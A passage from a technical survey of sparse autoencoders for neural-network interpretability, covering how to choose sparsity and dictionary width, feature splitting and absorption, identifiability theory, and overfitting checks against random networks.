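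$$\pi_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{latent } j \text{ is active}\mid x_n)$$

The sum of the πⱼ is the estimated L0, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

This should avoid the trap in the 50-feature model. If the algorithm starts with an L0 of 5, the average π is 0.1 instead of the correct 0.22, and the penalty for each active latent is about 0.9 nats too large. But when a feature is clearly present in the data, its latent is active anyway, and the next update raises π.

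Sheikh and colleagues tested recovery with 10 latents in 10 dimensions, with one latent active on average. The recovered directions became more accurate as the data grew from 1,000 to 512,000 points. From 128,000 points on, the error was below 0.006, where zero is perfect recovery. When the data came from a Laplace prior, the directions still improved with more data but remained less accurate. On a noisy photograph of a house, about 107 of the 256 available latents had a probability of being active clearly above zero.

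To be practical, the method uses an approximation that considers only a few plausible latents for each data point and caps how many can be active together, at between 3 and 8 in the main photograph tests. A cap below the true number would again reward mixing. With 200 active latents per token, there would be far too many combinations to list. BeFOND, the large probabilistic SAE described earlier, avoids listing them by treating the latents as independent once the token is known. But Sheikh and colleagues found that approximations of this kind are biased towards perpendicular atoms.

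Correlated features can give the wrong dictionary a higher marginal likelihood, even if the calculation is exact, because the prior treats latents as independent. In the earlier example of pigs and mammals, suppose "mammal" is active on 20% of tokens and "pig" on half of those, both with fixed strengths. Encoding which latents are active then takes 1.19 bits per token with the accurate latents and 0.94 with the mixed ones. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the mixed one has the higher marginal likelihood, and estimating the sparsity doesn't help. This error is less likely when the features' strengths vary separately, because the mixed latents then can't always reproduce both features.

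When two features A and B are less strongly correlated, every combination of them occurs. If it is clear from the data which features are active, the correct dictionary fits much better than a mixed one. But if B is weak relative to the noise, tilting A's atom towards B can improve the fit, because A's presence makes B more likely and the prior can't express this. A low L0 causes the same kind of tilt, though the tilt here should usually be smaller. Real SAEs leave a good deal of error, so many weak features could be affected.

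### Similarity between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure of sparsity that ignores reconstruction. When several latents absorb part of the same feature, their atoms become more alike, so they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms:

$$c_{dec}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|$$

If two otherwise perpendicular atoms i and j contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the same extra feature, their cosine becomes γᵢγⱼ. In the 50-feature model, the average cosine was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

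Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens per SAE. On Llama, the similarity had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it was high at low L0, fell sharply as L0 increased, and then stayed nearly flat over a long range. In both models, the elbow where the steep part ends was near an L0 of 200. The SAEs near the elbow also did best on more than 100 probing tasks, which test whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

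The agreement between the elbow and the probing scores is good evidence that a very low L0 damages SAEs, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true L0. Gao and colleagues found that more active latents improved probing but made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, so another benchmark could favour a lower L0. The proof behind the similarity measure also assumes that features are perpendicular. If related concepts naturally have similar directions, the dictionary with the least similar atoms may not be the correct one.

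Small amounts of mixing would be hard to detect. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every atom contained a shared component of 0.1, that average would rise by only about 10%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one too low. They tested only a few layers and assumed that features are linear. They expect the measure to be most useful where no labelled probing tasks exist, as with models of biology or chemistry. They also tried lowering L0 automatically during training until the similarity stopped falling, which worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

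The best L0 also depends on the width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the similarity was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Narrow dictionaries mix features even at their best L0, so tuning sparsity alone can't prevent the mixing.

### Thresholds for individual latents

Even if the true L0 averages 200, that value may not be right for a particular token or latent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with an L0 of 750, most activations projected less strongly onto its atoms than at an L0 of 200, a sign of less mixing. But a separate group of projections was unusually strong. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

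After training, BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, whereas JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each. The probability model behind the count penalty supports using separate thresholds. *AbsTopK* (2025) links both JumpReLU and TopK to that penalty. In the earlier formula, the penalty's weight λ depends on how often a latent is active, so the threshold does too. With a noise variance of 0.2 and active values of up to 10, the threshold is about 1.7 for a latent active on 1% of tokens and 2.4 for one active on 1 in 100,000.

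On Gemma, JumpReLU's probing scores fell much less than BatchTopK's at high L0. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. Plotting L0 against λ for a language model could reveal a similar plateau, which would be useful evidence of a natural sparsity. Training to a preset L0 hides any plateau. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, uses a controller that adjusts λ until the SAE reaches the requested L0.

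### A different number for each token

One argument for varying L0 between tokens is geometric. Lubana and colleagues prove that if k is no larger than the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of latents even for neighbouring activations. This number grows over the course of a text, so a k that suits early tokens may be too small for later ones.

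An early response, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), allocates a limited number of matches between tokens and latents. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to score a text's complexity and converts the score into k, the number of active latents, so more complex texts get a higher k. The user has to set the minimum and maximum k.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network alongside the SAE to predict k, the number of active latents, for each input. During training, a smooth version of TopK lets the reconstruction error influence the prediction. The learned k was larger for images that look more complex, such as those containing text or several objects, and smaller for images of single objects on plain backgrounds.

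However, SoftSAE doesn't determine the average L0. The user chooses a budget, and the loss includes a penalty that grows as the mean prediction approaches and passes it. Without this penalty, the network could keep lowering the error by activating more latents. SoftSAE's results were also mixed. On Gemma-2-2B with a budget of 40, it explained 84.6% of the variance, compared with 85.7% for TopK. It had less absorption (0.226 against 0.275), which occurs when a specific latent replaces a general one that should also be active. At a budget of 20, TopK was better on both measures. Training SoftSAE took about six hours, compared with two and a half for TopK.

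Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to remove the budget. If the atoms have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the code z should have about the same length as the activation vector x. Their top-AFA method therefore activates the largest latents until the two lengths match. If no two atoms have an absolute cosine above ε, they prove that

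$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(m-1)}\;\le\;\|z\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|x\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(m-1)}$$

The upper limit is meaningful only if ε(m − 1) is below 1. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions. At that size, some pair of atoms must have a cosine of at least 0.035, so ε(m − 1) is more than 400. The approximation can still work in practice. If the overlaps were random, they would mostly cancel, and the squared lengths would typically agree to within about 5%.

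Matching lengths doesn't identify the right number of latents, though. The dictionary that memorises its training vectors passes this test, since its single active latent has exactly the length of x. In the two-feature example, the latent halfway between A and B passes too. On GPT-2, top-AFA reconstructed better than TopK and BatchTopK at two of the three layers shown, but only when the length-matching term in its loss had a weight of 1/32. Other weights made it worse than TopK, so the user has to choose this weight instead of the sparsity.

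### One SAE for many budgets

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, let the user choose L0 after training. Their HierarchicalTopK loss averages the reconstruction error over every budget up to a maximum K:

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x-\hat x_j\|^2$$

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j largest latents. A single SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma-2 2B with K = 128, matched or beat separate SAEs trained at K = 32, 64 and 128. Each training step took almost the same time as an ordinary TopK step. The SAE's automated interpretability score was nearly the same with 128 active latents as with 32, but among the separately trained SAEs, the denser ones scored lower.

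But the HierarchicalTopK loss includes many budgets that may be too small. By the theorem above, tilting the dictionary slightly away from the correct one lowers the loss at every budget below the number of active features. A sufficiently large budget has no first-order effect to oppose this, so some mixing still lowers the average loss, at least for the simple SAEs that the theorem covers. If the true L0 on Gemma is near 200, even the largest budget was too small. Raising the number of active latents after training would not undo the mixing, because the dictionary is already fixed. Training HierarchicalTopK on the 50-feature model, with K well above 11, would show how much mixing the small budgets cause.

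## Is there a correct width?

If a network builds its activations from a fixed list of features, the correct width is the length of that list. In synthetic data, the experimenter wrote the list and can check an SAE against it. For a language model, researchers can only train SAEs at several widths and compare the latents. Such comparisons have revealed three ways in which latents differ from features, one of which gets worse as the dictionary narrows and another as it widens.

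### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrow dictionary. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found a single latent for weekdays in a GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents. An SAE with 49,152 latents had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and the other days, and the general latent's atom was close to the average of their atoms. Splitting does little harm if one can find all the specific latents.

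Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent fires, and the specific latent's atom takes over part of the general direction, as in the earlier example of "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for a first letter S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's spelling of the word, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S direction from its atom.

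Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature fired only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Matching the number of latents to the number of features therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE will recover each feature separately. In Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, absorption was more common at greater width and lower L0.

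Hedging happens when the dictionary is too narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE with fewer latents than features merges correlated features. For example, suppose perpendicular features A and B both have strength 1, B occurs only with A, half the tokens with A also have B, and only one latent is available to cover both features. If the latent's atom points along A, the average squared error on tokens with A is 0.5. Tilting the atom 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to 0.19. Raising L0 wouldn't help, because there is no second latent to activate.

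Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so there may be no width that avoids both.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by stitching, which adds latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent carries something the narrow SAE missed. If the error rises, the narrow SAE probably represented the same thing already, so the stitched SAE counts it twice.

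Bussmann and Leask used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every atom of the narrower SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest. When they added the latents to the narrowest SAE one at a time, the error fell for 628 of the 657 novel latents but rose for 598 of the other 879. Adding all the novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs, so the narrow dictionary was incomplete.

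Some of the other latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents from the narrower SAEs and seemed to combine them. Sparsity encourages such combinations. For example, if every object has one of three colours and one of three shapes, a dictionary with six atoms can describe each object using two active atoms. With nine atoms, one for each pair such as "blue square", only one atom needs to be active per object.

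To test whether latents in wide SAEs can be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each atom. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE.

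They concluded that no single width yields a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that users should choose a width to suit their task. The evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that latents in wide SAEs are combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Related concepts can also share a direction even if neither is a combination. These SAEs had an L0 of 35 to 44, low enough that sparsity could have caused some of the mixing.

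### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list does exist and that SAEs recover its most common entries first. They assume that every activation vector is exactly Dz, where D has M atoms and z has at most K non-negative active entries. They also assume that different sparse codes give clearly different activations. Formally, for some γ above zero,

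$$\|Dv\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|v\|_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

They prove in their first theorem that D is the only efficient dictionary if every set of K features can occur together with sufficiently varied strengths. No dictionary of this kind reproduces the activations exactly with fewer active latents than D, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active latents as D.

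Their second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer than M atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the most common features first. A nearly optimal dictionary of width m, trained with the right K, recovers feature i whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant C. This requires that no feature always accompanies another. A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, in which large enough dictionaries have latents for both the general and the specific features. If the theory is right, a narrow SAE finds the beginning of the correct list, and widening it adds further entries. The guarantee is weak, though. If pᵢ falls as 1/i², the number of features it covers grows like the square root of m, so doubling the width adds only about 41%. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

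Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, one from Google and one based on Llama, using SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% of the atoms for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every wider SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. Principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, usually had almost no overlap between collections, and the overlap never exceeded 15%.

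The third prediction was that general latents lost to splitting should return in wider dictionaries. At a width of 512, the best latent for texts beginning with "a" fired on 96% of texts beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% at 2,048 and was back up to 95% at 131,072. But the wider SAEs also had a higher L0, and the dip disappeared when the narrower ones had the same L0. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting.

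These results are good evidence that wide SAEs keep many of the directions that narrow ones find, but weaker evidence that those directions are atomic. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, so up to about half of an atom's squared length could be orthogonal to its match. The test also used embeddings of whole texts, and the experiment has not yet been repeated on a residual stream.

The theory also excludes combined latents by definition. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the third atom is a weighted sum of the other two, some code with three non-zero entries produces a zero vector. This violates the condition on D whenever K is at least 2. SAE training doesn't impose this condition, so the theorems don't rule out a real SAE adding combinations to a list of true features.

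### When the data determine a dictionary

Even with a known dictionary, the code may not be unique. David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a sufficient condition in 2003. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, a code is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, when it has fewer than

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

active entries. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, μ must be at least 0.019, so the condition can cover at most 26 active latents. With random directions, μ is about 0.12 and the condition covers only four. Real SAEs have an L0 well above either number. The bound describes the worst case, however, and results for typical sparse codes are far more generous.

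Identifying an unknown dictionary also requires varied data. The first theorem by Peng and colleagues requires examples of every set of K features. With 16,384 features and K = 50, there are about 10¹⁴⁶ such sets, more than any training corpus can include. If two features always occur together with the same relative strength, no amount of data can separate them.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have under an L1 penalty, without assuming anything about how the data arose. In such a dictionary, no latent fires only when another does, unless their atoms are identical. If a network represents both "dog" and "labrador", an optimal L1 dictionary must therefore split or absorb them at every width. Peng and colleagues reach a different answer for hierarchies because they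 limit the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, and exclude combined atoms.

Dorrell also shows where splitting ends. If two latents fire on one token, a single new atom pointing at that token's activation reconstructs it equally well for a smaller L1 penalty. With unlimited width, one optimal solution is the dictionary that memorises its training vectors. Width stops helping only when no residual is long enough to justify a new atom. Adding an atom along the residual r, with a small value t, changes the loss on that token by

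$$-2t\,\|r\|_2 + t^2 + \lambda t$$

This is negative for small t whenever r is longer than λ/2. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.2, a typical residual in 2,304 dimensions has length 21, so λ would have to exceed 43 to stop the dictionary from growing. Such a penalty would also switch off the active latents, because their average value was only 5.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, think that SAE features can't be identifiable because the training loss is computed on one layer in isolation. They propose studying how activations change from layer to layer, and prove that the data determine the eigenvalues of a linear description of that change. But the components that go with these eigenvalues were worse than principal components at predicting how edits affect a model's behaviour on a standard test, and they conclude that the identifiable object is not the legible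 one.

### Concepts on a circle

All these conditions assume that features are separate directions. Some concepts, such as the days of the week or colours, seem to lie along a curve or surface instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) is one of several recent studies of such concepts.

Suppose a concept can take any position on a circle of radius R, and m atoms spread evenly around the circle represent it, with one active at a time. The average squared error is about

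$$\frac{\pi^2 R^2}{3m^2}$$

Doubling the number of atoms divides the error by four but never brings it to zero. If two latents can be active, three atoms are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. The L1 penalty still favours more atoms, because the average sum of the two latent values falls from 1.65R with three atoms to 1.10R with six and 1.02R with twelve.

Description length gives a finite answer. With one active latent, doubling the number of atoms, m, adds ln 2 nats to the code whenever the concept occurs. If the other errors act like noise with standard deviation σ, the better fit outweighs this added length until m reaches about 1.3R/σ. For the same circle, that is 13 atoms when σ is R/10 and 53 when σ is R/40. Since σ measures the error left by the rest of the dictionary, improving the other latents would increase the best number of atoms for this concept.

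Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curves if their activations are correlated in the right way, and they recovered curved arrangements of dates and colours from small sets of latents. This may preserve the idea of atomic features, but it doesn't determine how many atoms an SAE should use for a circle. A block-sparse model, like those of Fel and colleagues, could represent the circle with a single two-dimensional block.

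### Dictionaries that set their own size

The width can change during training. The adaptive algorithm in *Dictionary learning* (Schnass, 2018) merges atoms whose cosine exceeds 0.7, deletes atoms that too few samples use reliably, and adds new atoms learned from the residuals. It also adjusts the number of active atoms, starting from one.

Schnass tested the method on synthetic data with 192 atoms in 128 dimensions, starting from 128, 192 or 512 random atoms. When six atoms were active on average, it recovered all 192 from every starting size. Recovery was harder with ten active atoms. When the method started from 512 atoms and used the lowest requirement for how often samples must use an atom, the final dictionary was 50% too large and contained only about half of the true atoms to the required accuracy.

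On patches from two photographs, the starting size again had little effect, but the minimum number of uses was decisive.

| Photograph | Atoms with a minimum of 266 uses | Atoms with a minimum of 532 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandrill | 106 | 54 |
| Peppers | 55 | 36 |

The smaller dictionaries reconstructed the patches almost as well as the larger ones. The ten most common atoms were more than ten times as common as the ten rarest, with no obvious gap between useful and useless atoms. With this method, researchers choose how common an atom must be instead of choosing the width.

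A Bayesian alternative is the Indian buffet process, a prior with no upper limit on the number of latents, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005. Token n uses an existing latent with probability c/n, where c is the number of earlier tokens that used it. It also introduces some new latents, on average α/n of them. The expected L0 is α, and the expected width after N tokens is

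$$\alpha\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right)$$

For an L0 of 100 and 500 million tokens, the expected width under the prior is about 2,060 latents, and each doubling of the data adds about 69. The width inferred from the data can differ from these expectations, but the prior already links width to L0 and assumes that the number of possible latents is unlimited.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda introduced in 2025, keep several widths at once. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested dictionaries:

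$$\sum_{s}\|x-\hat x_{1:s}\|_2^2$$

Here the sum runs over a list of widths, and the reconstruction for width s uses only the first s latents. If the narrowest dictionary has a latent for words starting with S but none for "short", the S latent has to fire on "short", which discourages absorption. But the inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are narrow. Chanin and colleagues proposed an improved variant based on this observation in their study of hedging.

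### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Late-2026 work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggests that most individual neurons are already understandable. If so, there may be no width to choose. In an MLP block, the number of neurons would already determine the width, with one latent per neuron, or two if a neuron's positive and negative sides count separately.

The residual stream has no such ready-made basis, and its dictionary would be overcomplete even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Each MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, and each neuron adds a direction to a stream of 2,304 dimensions. After 12 blocks, the stream contains contributions from 110,592 neurons, or 48 times as many directions as dimensions.

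Using these output directions as the dictionary would avoid the choice of width, but the dictionary would leave out what the attention layers and word embeddings contribute. Several neurons in different blocks might also write the same concept. The remaining polysemantic neurons would need splitting, and merging duplicates would again raise the question of the dictionary's size.

### What a criterion can estimate

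A selection criterion can return a width even if no true width exists. The eight GPT-2 SAEs are an example. If all latents fire equally often, specifying which ones are active takes about L0 × (ln(m/L0) + 1) nats per token. The table compares the increase in this code length with the improvement in fit, treating the errors as independent Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions.

| Width doubled to | Improvement in fit, nats per token | Increase in code length, nats per token |
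|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 44 | 31 |
| 24,576 | 34 | 24 |
| 49,152 | 37 | 26 |
| 98,304 | 22 | 41 |

The shortest description uses 49,152 latents. This estimate is fragile. If correlated errors made each improvement 30% smaller, the first three doublings would all roughly break even, and any width from 6,144 to 49,152 would do about equally well. The widest SAE may also have needed more than its 300 million training tokens.

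Description length would have selected the 49,152-latent SAE, the same one whose latents the meta-SAE broke into parts. The evidence from Leask and colleagues therefore suggests that many latents in the selected dictionary are combinations. The criterion estimates which of the available SAEs gives the shortest description of these activations, and the latents of that SAE need not match the network's features.

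The answer also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the atomic theory is right, pᵢ falls as 1/i², and an atom is worth including once it has appeared a fixed number of times. Ten times as much text would then justify a dictionary about 3.2 times as wide. The chosen width would reflect how many atoms appear often enough in the corpus, and it would keep growing with more text until every atom was included.

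The number of persistent atoms may be a better target than the width. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, about 2,800 to 3,000 of the 4,096 atoms reappeared in every wider SAE. This number depends on L0 and on the cosine required for a match, but measuring it doesn't require a noise variance or a prior. Matching atoms across SAEs could also be useful whatever width is chosen, because it shows which atoms don't depend on that choice.

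## The ways a dictionary can overfit

Even an atom that reappears in every wider SAE may reflect something other than the network's features. In statistics, a model overfits when it fits its training sample better than new data from the same source. An SAE that avoids this may still mislead by describing structure that the network had before any training, or the peculiarities of one collection of text. It may also score well on a benchmark because someone used that benchmark to choose its settings.

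### Memorising the training tokens

The standard check for overfitting compares reconstruction on training tokens with reconstruction on new ones, but papers rarely report both. Sometimes the test figure alone can bound the difference. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images for a dictionary of 8,192 latents, trained for 100 passes over the training images. Explained variance can't exceed 1, so the training figure was at most 0.0022 higher.

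Large SAEs for language models are often trained on each token only once. The SAE that OpenAI used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had 2.1 million latents and was trained in a single pass through 136 billion tokens. In a single pass, training computes the loss on each batch before the SAE has learned from it, so the training loss is close to a held-out loss.

The optimism formula also predicts a small gap. The decoder has md weights and N tokens supply Nd numbers, so training error should be lower than the error on new tokens by a fraction of about 2m/N. This is 0.003% for OpenAI's SAE and 0.013% for an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on 500 million tokens. The true gap may be a few times larger because training searches for the decoder's atoms, but it would still be tiny.

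The average hides the rare latents. With 500 million tokens, a latent active on one token in a million has 500 examples from which to learn the 2,304 coordinates of its atom. Having fewer examples than coordinates isn't fatal, because each example gives a reading of every coordinate. Suppose the latent contributes a vector of length a whenever it is active, and everything else acts as noise of variance σ² per coordinate. Averaging n examples then gives an atom whose cosine similarity with the true direction is about

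$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d\sigma^2/(n a^2)}}$$

The table uses the noise variance of 0.2 from earlier examples.

| Training tokens | Examples of the latent | Cosine if a = 5 | Cosine if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 50 million | 50 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 500 million | 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

On the tokens where a latent is active, the gap between the error on training text and on new text is about 2/n of the error, where n is the number of training examples that activate the latent. The gap is 0.4% with 500 examples and 40% with five. Averaged over all tokens, however, a rare latent adds no more to the gap than a common one, so overall explained variance can't be used to identify unreliable atoms. Identifying them requires comparing the error on training and new text for each latent separately.

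The encoder can overfit more easily than the decoder. When a latent has 500 linearly independent examples in 2,304 dimensions, some encoder direction fits any 500 target values exactly, including their noise. Only the half-billion tokens on which the latent should stay off constrain that direction. The examples may also lack variety. If all 500 come from copies of one boilerplate sentence, the latent effectively has one example and will memorise the sentence.

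In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models with between 5 million and 500 million tokens, using each activation once. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAEs trained on 500 million. But for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

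A shortage of examples can't explain most of those mismatches. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 50, the average latent is active about 15,000 times in 5 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data makes two SAEs more similar if, among other conditions, the data determine the features and training finds the best solution. Real SAEs may fail either of these conditions.

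### Latents in networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. For each model they compared five versions:

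- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same random model with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) put back
- a control, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector

A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, then used the explanations to judge where each latent was active. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. Training on ten times as many tokens gave similar results for the two models tested.

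Testing on held-out text wouldn't detect these latents. For example, one latent in a fully random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it would also be active on "Stark" in held-out text.

The defence of SAEs is that a random network still carries structure from its inputs. Each token has the same embedding every time, so the input to the first layer is already a dictionary of about 50,000 atoms with one active. If x = Dz + ε and a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, then

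$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying x by W changes the atoms but not the codes, so a criterion that finds the right width and sparsity for x should find about the same values for Wx, even though W is not learned. The control destroys this structure, which would explain its low scores. Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors through a small random network, sparse codes described the outputs almost as well as they described outputs from structured inputs.

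A latent for "Stark" can thus correctly describe a random network, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to training. The trained models also had some latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the random networks, latents active on more kinds of token were harder to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to social scenes. The error came from testing many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Random networks pose a harder problem because the effects found in them are real. For example, a simple classifier, or probe, can predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a randomly initialised BERT model better than chance, even under cross-validation.

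The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks scoring at least as high}}{B+1}$$

No layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment significantly better than 100 random versions of the model, though every layer did better than guessing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone predicted the locations of places with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to 0.38, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison requires only 20 random networks to get a p-value below 0.05.

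*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. On Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 had an explained variance of 0.85. Fixing the atoms at random directions lowered this to 0.58, while letting them move but keeping their cosine similarity to their random starting directions at 0.8 or above gave 0.79. BatchTopK SAEs with this looser restriction nearly matched fully trained ones on automated explanations (0.88 against 0.90).

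The looser restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. That is far more than chance would give, since random directions are almost perpendicular. Keeping the atoms completely fixed is a stricter test, and fixed atoms did worse than trained ones on reconstruction and on RAVEL, the attribute-editing test. But they matched trained atoms on some probing tests, probably because a few of 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

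### Fitting the text instead of the network

An SAE learns only from the activations its training text produces. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the reconstruction error for a single token falls as the token becomes more common, so the SAE "effectively memorizes the most common tokens". Held-out text from the same source has the same common tokens, so the same allocation of latents scores well on it.

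*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used this dependence deliberately. It trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, with widths from 16,384 to about a million latents. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. They also learned latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste, while the examples from Google's SAEs included latents for "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

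Memorisation is unlikely to explain this gain. By the 2m/N formula, it would lower the training error by about 0.3% at 65,536 latents and 4% at a million. A better explanation is that a dictionary has a limited number of atoms, and training on medical text leads it to use more of them for medicine. The language model was the same in both cases, so its features can't explain why the dictionaries differ.

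The training text was also narrow in style, since about 94% of the examples came from one set of entrance-exam questions. One latent listed as clinically relevant was active on "prolapse" in both "prolapse of the mitral valve" and "uterine prolapse". Its label was "Lapse", so it may track a piece of a word more than a medical idea.

Training an SAE on specialised text can help when the question is about that domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text lacked features for refusing requests, while those trained on chat data had them. Testing on held-out pretraining text could not have revealed the omission, however the text was split.

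*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model had generated from an empty prompt, to avoid relying on outside text. The share of "fake" latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of random token sequences, was lower in five of seven models. However, this measure mostly catches latents that are active nearly everywhere, which need not be artefacts of the text. Training on the generated text also did not make latents more reproducible than training on web text.

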